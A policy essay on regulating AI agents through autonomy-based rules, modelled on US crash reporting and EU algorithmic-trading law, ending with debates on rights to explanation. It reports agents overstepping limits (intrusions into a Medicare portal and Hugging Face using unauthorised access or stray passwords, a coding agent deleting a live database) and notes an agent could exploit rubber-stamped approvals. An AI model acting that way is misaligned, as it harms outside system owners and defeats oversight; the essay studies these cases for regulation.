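A start-up that builds a strong agent on somebody else's model can escape rules based on training compute or company size. Existing rules on automated cars and automated trading avoid this problem because they depend on how much a machine does without a person. In the United States, a carmaker must report certain crashes if its software was helping to drive. In the EU, an investment firm must notify regulators if an algorithm sets the details of its orders. Neither duty requires measuring how capable the software is or finding a person it made a decision about.

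### The levels of driving automation

Since 2021, the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automation. Before that, the agency learned of these crashes haphazardly, from news stories, the police or companies that chose to get in touch, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

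The order relies on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which starts at Level 0, no automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the other five levels:

- Level 1 helps with either steering or speed, but not both at once.
- Level 2 can control both at once, but the driver must stay fully engaged.
- Level 3 does all the driving in some circumstances, and the driver must be ready to take over when the system requests it.
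- Level 4 does all the driving in certain circumstances, such as within one city, and needs nobody ready to take over.
- Level 5 does all the driving everywhere.

The order covers Level 2 systems and, more strictly, Levels 3 to 5, which it calls automated driving systems. The levels describe how designers intend the driver and the software to share the driving, not how well the car drives. A prototype robotaxi that drives badly and has an employee behind the wheel counts as an automated driving system if the finished version is meant to drive itself, so it faces stricter reporting than an excellent Level 2 system.

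### What a company must report

A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Failed attempts to switch the system on also count. The window allows for the time it takes to hand over control, and it stops a company from avoiding a report because the software switched off a second before impact.

| Worst result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
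|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag opening, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
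| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

An operator may have to report a crash even if its car touched nothing. When a robotaxi brakes sharply and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post, the operator must report the crash if somebody alleges that the braking contributed to it. The deadline runs from the day the company receives information about the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The duty applies only to the companies NHTSA names, currently 106, not to drivers.

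NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency made the definition of a crash "both broad and objective" so that companies would have to make fewer judgement calls. A carmaker mostly has to find out whether an air bag opened or somebody went to hospital, whereas OpenAI, under California's SB 53, had to judge whether its models' deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

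### The 2025 amendment

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* give the reasons for extending the deadline to five days. The one-day limit required companies to have staff available every weekend and holiday, while NHTSA's own follow-up often didn't start for several days. Companies also tended to call the agency directly about the most serious crashes.

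The amendment also reduced the number of reportable crashes. It ended the requirement to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and dropped Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a tow-away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* specifically criticizes the Level 2 change. The objection has some merit, because millions of privately owned cars have Level 2 systems and a car can be wrecked without its air bags deploying.

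Companies no longer have to file a report for any month in which they had no crashes, and usually only one company has to report each crash. These changes save work without losing much information.

In May 2026, after receiving fourteen comments, NHTSA left the order unchanged. One commenter wanted it to drop Level 2 systems, but NHTSA refused because reports on them had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to require data on near misses or miles driven, mainly because of the burden on companies. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and in July 2026 NHTSA was still drafting a proposal to turn it into permanent regulation.

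### What the reports led to

From mid-June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The cost seems low for that result. NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours and that reporting costs the whole industry roughly $2.4 million a year in labour, assuming far more reports than companies were filing in 2025.

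Avride, a developer whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas, shows how reports filed under the order can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened an investigation on 6 May because of such reports. It had watched videos of 16 crashes in which Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down or hit stationary objects. An employee was in the driver's seat each time, and the only known injury was minor. NHTSA asked for more information in June, and Avride reviewed the crashes and its own records of near misses. On 19 August it recalled the software on 223 vehicles.

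According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride finished correcting the fault on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. The recall therefore mostly documented an earlier repair, although Avride was also installing a new collision warning for its employees. Still, a pattern of small crashes led to an official defect finding before anyone was badly hurt. SB 53 would not count crashes like these as a catastrophe even if a frontier model had been driving.

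### Faults in the data

Companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to get mileage figures from the robotaxi company Waymo and the federal highway agency. They also read each crash narrative to decide whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of Level 4 crash involvements definitely or possibly met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had such crashes at a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers warn that reading every narrative will become unsustainable as the number of reports grows.

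A high crash count can also be misleading about fault. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, examined 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 and found that the automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes where its automated system was engaged.

Companies vary greatly in how well they detect crashes. Robotaxis record nearly everything, but a manufacturer of privately owned Level 2 cars may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a company with better data collection may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Such a company can still report late. Claims Journal (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla in 2025 over reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes, and that Tesla blamed the delays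 on a data collection fault it had since fixed.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to keep confidential the three items an outsider would most want to see: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) asked in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* how much the public can learn from such redacted records. The order also does not require anyone to contact the people hurt. A victim's family can search the public file, but it gives the month of the crash rather than the exact date and may omit the description of what happened.

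Crash reports miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and its recall filing listed no collisions. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, since most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix was supposedly in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

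### Algorithmic trading

The EU's MiFID II directive (2014/65/EU), which has applied since January 2018, imposes duties on algorithmic trading before anything goes wrong. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". Software that only passes orders to an exchange or confirms them doesn't count.

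Suppose a fund manager in Frankfurt decides to sell 500,000 shares and a broker's program splits them into small orders and picks the moment for each. That is algorithmic trading, even though a human made the decision to sell. A supplementary regulation settles most doubtful cases by treating human intervention as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order according to set parameters. A firm therefore can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve the overall plan. This test is stricter than the GDPR's "solely" or the test in Colorado's interim draft, both of which exempt a company if a human reviewer really weighs the case.

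Article 17 of the directive sets out the main duties:

- **Notice.** The firm must tell the regulator in its home country, and the regulator of any exchange where it trades this way as a member, that it engages in algorithmic trading. The home regulator can then demand a description of its strategies, the limits on its systems, its risk controls and its test results.
- **Records.** The firm must keep records of these matters. High-frequency traders, whose programs send very large numbers of orders at great speed, must also store every order, cancellation and trade in time sequence. They have to keep these for five years.
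- **Controls.** The firm must test its systems, monitor them and set trading limits. Detailed rules require a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. A firm that buys its software from somebody else remains fully responsible.

Exchanges have corresponding duties. They must be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement and identify which algorithm generated an order. Nearly all this information goes to regulators, who receive only some of it automatically. The public and the people on the other side of a trade have no right to it.

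These controls reduce harm but don't always prevent it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, whose rules derive from the same directive, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. An algorithm received the rest and sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

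### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. That September, the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly reported that an investment firm had started a program at 2.32pm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

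High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. With invented numbers, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts around until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, although there were no more real buyers than before. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading stopped the fall in prices.

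By then the disorder had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less. The exchanges cancelled those trades, but someone whose shares had sold automatically at half their earlier price did not meet the 60% cut-off and bore the loss.

None of the affected-person rules would have given that investor an explanation. The selling program processed no personal data and made no decision about anyone, and the firm running it couldn't have known who would lose money. An individual letter would also have explained little, because the loss came from many programs reacting to one another. An account of the whole market was more useful, but regulators took almost five months to assemble one, and it was incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, alleging that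 his program had contributed to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such deceptive orders, though economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The case would have been very hard to bring without detailed order records.

MiFID II would not have applied to an American market. A notice that the firm used algorithms would have prevented nothing, but a rule like MiFID II's Article 17 would have required the firm to set suitable trading limits, which its program lacked.

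### What AI agents lack

Autonomy works as a trigger in these two fields partly because people there agree on what it means. Researchers have proposed autonomy scales for AI agents, but none has the standing of the SAE levels. This may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, since MiFID II uses a single definition with no levels. An agent's autonomy can also change from hour to hour, for instance if its user stops approving each action. The crash order deals with the same difficulty because it makes the duty depend only on whether the system was engaged around the time of the crash.

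Each set of rules also covers a single, bounded activity. NHTSA can list the companies that have to report, and every exchange knows which firms trade directly on it. A general-purpose agent might edit a program, pay an invoice and log in to someone else's server in one night. No authority has a list of everyone running such agents, and it would be hard to write one definition of a reportable event that fits all these activities. An agent confined to one job, such as purchasing, is more like the trading program.

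The regulators in these fields can also understand what they receive. NHTSA's investigators watched Avride's videos and knew what a bad lane change looks like. The EU's AI Office has technical staff too, but only 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. California's incident reports go to an emergency office that can't recall a model. More staff would help, but specialists in agent logs would still need some agreement on which behaviour is abnormal.

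The main difference between AI agents and cars or trading programs is that outsiders are less likely to see what an agent did. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, so NHTSA can check whether companies have reported what they should. An exchange has its own copy of every order it receives. Services Australia, by contrast, learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal from OpenAI's email, and OpenAI apparently took most or all of 54 days to notice it. Some agent actions leave a second record, such as a payment in a bank's files. But if an agent reads files on a poorly monitored server, the company that runs the agent may hold the only usable record, and it would have to report itself.

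## What an autonomy rule for AI agents would require

A legislator could base an autonomy rule for AI agents on one of the scales researchers have published. But the scales measure different things, and researchers didn't write any of them for a statute.

### One research agent on two scales

Feng and colleagues sort agents into levels by what the user does while the agent works. They illustrate the levels with a single research agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

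| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user which topics to pursue. The user can pause it and comment but can't take over. |
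| L4 | Approver | The agent picks its own sources and data, and stops only for things like a password or a sign-off. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log or switch it off. |

The model and its tools are the same in every row. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal had a similar task, researching medical spending.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent on its autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of its goals, and the range of tasks it can handle. Autonomy runs from A.0 to A.5, on a scale they adapted from the levels of driving automation. Efficacy, from E.0 to E.5, is how much the agent can change its surroundings. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model that could operate a browser, at A.3 and E.3. The research agent has similar tools, so its efficacy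 rating would be about the same in every row of the table, while its autonomy rating would rise from around A.1 to A.5.

Rating efficacy separately from autonomy is useful for a law about harm. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, also gets A.3 for autonomy, but only E.1 for efficacy because it cannot affect anything outside the game. A duty based on autonomy alone would treat AlphaGo the same as the browser agent.

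The efficacy scale distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where an agent affects the world only through people. An agent that deletes another company's database fits none of these well, since no person stands in between and nothing physical moves. An agent with substantial impact would score E.3 or E.4, depending on which environment is chosen.

The scales also don't match. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, treats A.3 as equivalent to L2. *Defining AI Agents* describes another scale, on which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, whereas on Feng's scale the user is the consultant at level 3. A statute that covered "level 3 and above" would have to name its scale and deal with products that span several levels. The *Index* places ordinary chat at L1 and the "deep research" mode of the same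 kind of product at L3 to L5.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy by running the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding more and more human help until it reaches a target success rate. For example, an agent might complete 55% of the tasks alone, 70% when a user approves its actions, and 85% when the user also advises it. It would be an L3 agent with a target of 80%, L4 with 60%, and L5 with 50%. A higher target therefore makes the agent look less autonomous, so a developer hoping to avoid a duty would argue for a high one. The test also doesn't show how customers use the agent, and a company can leave an unreliable L3 agent running all night with nobody to advise it.

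These levels are more useful inside a company, which knows how it runs its own agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for rating agents that a company builds for its own use. It adopts Feng's levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

### Four properties a law could use

A legislator could skip the levels and base the rule on a more concrete property, such as whether a person approves each action, how long the agent works unattended, whether it can write data or spend money, or whether it accesses systems its deployer doesn't own.

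Approval helps because a wrong payment then requires two mistakes, the agent's and the reviewer's. But reviewers get tired. An employee who spends ten seconds on each of 300 approval requests a day spends 50 minutes on them, and hardly anyone reads the two-hundredth request as carefully as the first. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem. They add that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. A deployer that wanted to avoid a duty could also tell staff to approve every request.

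How long an agent works unattended is easy to read from a log, and it matters because mistakes accumulate. If one step in 1,000 goes harmfully wrong, a run of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of at least one such mistake, and a run of 1,000 steps about 63%. But an agent that spends a week summarising its company's own documents is less dangerous to outsiders than one that can delete a customer's files in its first minute. A time limit would also be easy to evade, because a company could split a ten-hour job into sixty ten-minute runs, each starting where the last one stopped.

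Permission to write or spend is a better indicator of possible harm. An agent with read-only access to an inbox can't send or delete anything, provided the connection itself lacks those functions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* uses this example and warns that telling a model "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not obey. However, this property covers only the access a deployer granted, and several agents in the 2026 incidents used access that nobody had given them. Reading secret files can do damage too. A deployer could also evade the rule by having a read-only agent draft instructions that an ordinary program then carries out.

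Of the possible tests for autonomy, an agent's reach into other people's systems tracks harm to outsiders most closely. Staufer and colleagues note that the agents companies build with HubSpot's Breeze work mostly on internal databases, which limits their effect on the outside world. But any agent that opens a web page reaches into somebody else's system, so a rule based on reach alone would cover almost every agent with a browser. The rule would also depend on who owns the systems and data involved, which gets complicated when a company stores its clients' data on a rented server. A supplier might try to get around the rule by writing a blanket consent into its terms of use.

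The best trigger for the rule seems to be an agent getting past an access control or changing something that belongs to an outsider. Both are events, so nobody has to assign the agent an autonomy level beforehand. The rule can then exempt an action that a person approved, as long as that person saw what it would affect. The rule can leave out how long the agent works unattended.

### Identifiers, logs, registers and inventories

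An autonomy rule for AI agents is useful only if someone can find out what an agent did and whose it was. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three kinds of measure: identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Identifiers cover more than watermarks, which mark only text, images or audio, because they also apply when an agent uses an outside service. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that identifiers indicate which developer is accountable.

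One kind of identifier already works. When OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requests a web page, it attaches a digital signature. The website checks the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes, and a match confirms that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature alone doesn't reveal which user sent the agent.

An identifier won't help much if an agent gets in with a stray password, because the victim's records may show only the password owner's account. The deployer's log matters more in that case. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes records that include who requested an action, who approved it, whose account the agent used, who owns the destination, whether the agent wrote anything there and whether the action is reversible. A deployer could use those fields to work out quickly whom it had to notify.

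Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes registering agents, much as states register companies. Someone suing a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders, because the company has filed an official address for legal papers. Hadfield wants the law to similarly tie each agent publicly to an accountable person or business. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid, so a government could largely shut an agent out of the market by revoking its registration.

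A register of agents would help the sawmill owner in Lyon, who could look up who was responsible for the purchasing agent that negotiated with her. It would do less for the owner of a hacked server, who never agreed to deal with an agent and had no reason to check the register. OpenAI had more than 1,000 agents running in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, so registering the organisation and having its agents carry its identifier would be more practical than registering each agent.

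*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers start with an inventory of every external action their agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For a customer-service agent, the list might include searching order histories, issuing refunds and sending emails. A provider can't foresee that an agent will use a password it happens to find, but the deployer can spot unlisted actions by comparing the inventory with the agent's log.

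### What the developers of 30 agents disclosed

Staufer and colleagues recorded what was publicly known about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as release date, approval requirements and safety tests, using public documents and corrections from the companies. When the researchers invited corrections, only 23% of the companies responded, and four gave substantive comments.

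A review of 30 AI agents found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields (56%). For 25 of the agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself and not just the underlying model. The share of empty safety fields was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Browser agents were also among the most autonomous, operating mostly at autonomy levels L4 or L5, so more autonomy did not bring more disclosure.

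Outsiders often couldn't recognise these agents:

- For 21 agents, the researchers found no sign that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI.
- Seven published stable identifiers that a website could use to verify them.
- Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers.
- One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

Records for users were better, though uneven. Ten agents gave a detailed trace of their actions and six gave a summary. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that ran autonomously had none.

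An empty field means that the researchers found nothing, and enterprise customers may get documents privately. The survey is also nearly a year old, and it leaves out agents that companies use only internally, such as those in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports more recent data from the security company Arkose Labs, in which 97.7% of the agent sessions that the company classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose Labs has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figure is consistent with the index.

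### A specimen rule

The rule below is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. "AI agent" here means software in which a model chooses the steps, so a program that only carries out steps a person fixed in advance doesn't count.

An autonomy rule would apply when an AI agent takes either of two kinds of action and no person approved that particular action after seeing what it would affect. The first is getting past a login or other access control without the system owner's permission. The second is changing, deleting or blocking data, money or a service that somebody outside the deployer's organisation owns or has a contract for, without their agreement. Within 72 hours of learning of the action, the deployer would have to notify the system's owner and anyone whose data, money or service was affected, or notify the regulator if it couldn't identify or reach them. If the deployer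 is a private individual, the company that supplies the agent would have to give notice instead. The notice would state what the agent did and when, how it got access, what it read or changed, what the deployer has done since, and whom to contact. A developer or supplier that learned of the action would have to tell the deployer within 24 hours and hand over its records of it. The deployer would also have to keep a list of the actions its agents may take in outside systems and compare it with their logs at least every seven days. It could delete the logs after six months.

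The weekly comparison makes companies look for intrusions. If the comparison catches an action, the system's owner hears within ten days. Services Australia waited 83 days to hear. The comparison would have shown the test file that OpenAI's agent created on the portal's server as an unlisted action.

### Four tests

A shop's customer-service agent looks up orders, issues refunds and changes deliveries. If a customer asks it to cancel an order and it does, the autonomy rule doesn't apply because the customer has agreed. If it instead cancels the order of a different customer with the same surname, the shop owes that customer a notice, which could be a short email. If it refuses someone a refund, no notice is due because it hasn't changed anything the customer owned. That customer would want reasons, and a rule based on who is affected is better suited to requiring them.

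Suppose a software firm asks a coding agent to clear out old test data, and the agent deletes a live database that three client companies use. A rule about entering other people's systems would not cover the deletion, because the firm owns the server. The specimen rule does, because the clients have a contract for the service. The firm would owe the notice even if an engineer had approved a request that read only "run cleanup", because the engineer couldn't see what the cleanup would delete. If only the firm used the database, it would owe no notice.

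A research agent might read 3,000 public web pages, some on sites that use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away. No notice is due, because the agent changes nothing and a robots.txt file is a request, not an access control. If the agent logs in with a password it found on one of the pages, the rule applies at once. Tests meant to keep bots out are harder to classify. Staufer and colleagues found one agent whose developer advertises its ability to get past them. If every such test counted as an access control, some websites would receive thousands of notices. Requiring agents to sign their requests would be more useful, since a site that can recognise an agent can block it without waiting for a notice.

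A company might run a script every night that deletes accounts nobody has used for two years. If a bug makes it delete active accounts, the customers lose as much as the software firm's clients did, but the specimen rule does not cover them, because a person fixed the script's steps in advance. This exemption is hard to justify to the customers. The best defence is that without it, the rule would become a general duty to report software faults, which would need a much larger regulator. The exemption also needs a limit, because a company could run a script that an agent wrote. If no person reviewed the script, the rule should treat its actions as the agent's.

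The rule also doesn't cover the agent that tripled Northfield's minimum length of employment, because that agent changed only its own company's policy and future applicants have no contract with Northfield. So an autonomy rule about outsiders' property can't replace a rule about decisions.

### Objections

Deployers often change their agents' settings. An agent that needs approval for every email on Monday may be sending them alone by Thursday. Feng and colleagues propose certificates, issued by an independent body, that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change of tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, so an agent whose owner adds a tool every week would need constant recertification, even if minor updates could go through faster, as they suggest. The specimen rule avoids this because it depends on what the agent did, not on its level. The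 company still needs to know what the settings were when the agent acted. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends regularly saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and policies, which would be enough in most cases.

A harder problem is that several companies usually share control. One develops the model, another builds the agent on it, and a third deploys it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that duties based on disclosure by the provider don't adequately address it. Staufer and colleagues write that HubSpot can't foresee every use of its Breeze platform, and the business using it can't inspect the model. The specimen rule makes the deployer answerable to outsiders, since it chose the task and granted the access, and requires the other companies to supply what they know. A florist whose agent damages a supplier's system may still have to send a notice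 it barely understands, based on records from a company on another continent. But the supplier would at least have one local business to contact, instead of three that each refer it to the others.

Logs can expose private data. A complete log of an agent that handles email would contain a copy of every message it opened. Chan and colleagues consider what their measures would mean for privacy and for the concentration of power. The specimen rule requires the deployer to record the time, action, destination and account, but not the text of the messages. The deployer keeps the log, so a few large developers don't accumulate records of everybody's business, and a victim receives only the part about its own system. Deleting logs after a set period, which *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) lists among the ways to protect users' privacy, limits the damage if they leak. Some risk remains because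 the destinations alone can be revealing, for example if they include a cancer clinic's booking page.

The rule would burden small firms most. A weekly check that takes half an hour would take 26 hours a year, which is a lot for a firm of ten people that may never have an incident. Most of that work is comparing two lists, which software can do. Suppliers could build the comparison into their products, since a third of the agents in the index already produced detailed traces. A legislator could also drop the weekly check for agents that have no access to outside systems. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because a deleted database is lost whatever the size of the firm whose agent deleted it. The records would also help some firms. In an Arkose Labs survey of 300 business leaders that Stojan cites, only 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an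 incident.

A record of what an agent did doesn't explain why it did it. Kolt observes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents can produce more detailed records than human agents do and still be black boxes. Chan and colleagues likewise distinguish visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system generated a particular output. The owner of a damaged system usually needs the record first, because someone can restore a deleted database without knowing why the model deleted it.

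The reasons for an intrusion matter more for preventing the next one. A good log helps there too, because investigators can use it to rerun the agent and test whether removing the stray password or rewording the task makes intrusions rarer.

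## Who is owed an account: the arguments

The owner of a damaged server would obviously find a record of what an AI agent did there useful. It is less obvious why the law should entitle the owner to that record, or whether anyone else should get one. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly argued about decisions like the loan refusal, and their arguments support different conclusions when an agent's action isn't about any particular person.

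### The argument for telling the person concerned

Affected-person rules usually rest on an argument like this:

1. Anyone who uses power over a person owes that person an explanation.
2. The explanation helps the person contest the decision, correct a mistake or plan what to do next.
3. People whom the decision isn't about have no such claim.
4. So a transparency duty should start with a decision about somebody, and the information should go to that person.

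*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) defends the link between power and explanation. It opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. K. can't obey rules he doesn't know or appeal against a charge nobody names. A real example is Washington, D.C., which rated its teachers with a model and used the ratings in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

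K. and the teachers lack what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy". People have it when they can influence the rules, adjust their behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Their interest in it creates a right to explanation only in hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid, such as the courts or a welfare system, and only when the stakes are high. Even then, explanations must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, without placing an unreasonable burden on decision-makers.

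This is much narrower than the claim that all power creates a duty to explain. It needs to be, because someone who ends a relationship has power over the other person's life but no legally enforceable duty to give them reasons. Vredenburgh's version covers credit, which people need for many other things, but leaves open how much of the labour market it applies to.

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the same right on trust instead. They argue that people who consent to a company's use of their data rely on an assurance, so the company must be ready to explain itself afterwards. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, defends the right in the AI Act as a way to correct an imbalance of information and power. The trust argument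 fits AI agents poorly, because the owner of a hacked server never consented to anything. The imbalance does exist in that case, but between a company and an organisation rather than a consumer.

### Whether explanations help

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, doubt that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. They consider explanations of single bureaucratic decisions, explanations that citizens could demand because the use of public power must be justified by public reasons, and explanations of whole automated systems. In each case they conclude that the right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies in other areas. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such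 cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

One of Vredenburgh's own examples gives them some support. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, took personality tests, and got none of the jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Nobody had explained anything to Behm, but this one piece of evidence was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint.

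Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and couldn't tell from a score alone what was wrong with the test. Employers who check credit scores, for instance, may be using them to judge trustworthiness, which the scores probably measure badly. Applicants can't object to that reasoning if they don't know about it. This is a fair answer, but it shows a need for expert help at least as much as for explanations. Vredenburgh accepts this and would give people free advisers as part of the right, much as caseworkers help people through a welfare system. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

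American discrimination law can already require an employer to justify its hiring method when there is evidence of unfairness across many decisions. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Federal guidance treats anything below 80% as a warning sign, and the employer then has to justify its method. Vredenburgh thinks this does more for accountability than requiring an employer to state its motives in every case.

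A technical objection, made in an article in Tech Policy Press, is that explanations worked out after the fact only approximate what a complex model did and become less reliable as models grow more complex. Vredenburgh's solution is to explain the rule at a high level and leave out the model's inner workings.

Once campaigners had publicised how Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme worked, people could spot the mistake in their own notices without an individual explanation. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year to decide whether they had received too much in benefits. Somebody who earned A$26,000 between January and June and then claimed benefits while out of work would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which they earned nothing, so the system would calculate that they owed money. That scheme had a simple rule to publicise,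 but a letting agent's AI agent that picks five tenants out of 80 may not. For high-stakes decisions that impose harm or deny people something they are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out systems that leave people unable to learn how to comply.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, worries instead that a correct explanation can leave people less free. The concern is with counterfactual explanations, the kind the CJEU described in CK's case, which state what would have changed the result. If Northfield told Ms Ortega that one more year in her job would be enough, she would know how to get a loan, but she might also turn down a better job to satisfy a scorecard whose reasoning she can't question. Pamuk imagines a child-protection algorithm that tells parents to move house or give up alcohol if they want to keep their child. Few parents would refuse, whether or not the advice made sense.

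This objection is stronger against a bare list of changes than against explanations in general, since somebody who knows the reasons for a rule can at least argue with it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people get the appearance of a remedy but little practical help. Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation of a benefits decision can't get it overturned if there is no appeals process. Explanations therefore help the people who receive them mainly where somebody has the power to change the outcome and the recipient has help in asking for a change.

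### What other people can claim

The idea that people outside the decision have no claim fits badly with Vredenburgh's own account. One of the three abilities is influence over the rules, and the main example is the American practice of publishing proposed regulations with reasons and inviting comments. The Federal Communications Commission did this in 2017 when it proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, so its reasons went to the whole public before the repeal had affected anyone. By the same logic, people who might apply to Northfield next year have some interest in learning why it now requires three years in a job. Their claim is weaker than a citizen's, because a private lender doesn't have to give everyone an equal say.

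Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, goes further and argues that explanations are owed first to the political community. Computational systems give a few people one-way control over others' prospects, options and beliefs. Such power is acceptable only if its holders stay within proper limits and have the right to use it, and citizens must be able to check both. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 litter wardens at random and keeps no record. The wardens can't prove their authority, so it is doubtful that their orders to pick up litter give anyone a reason to obey. The powerful must therefore be able to explain themselves to any reasonably competent citizen.

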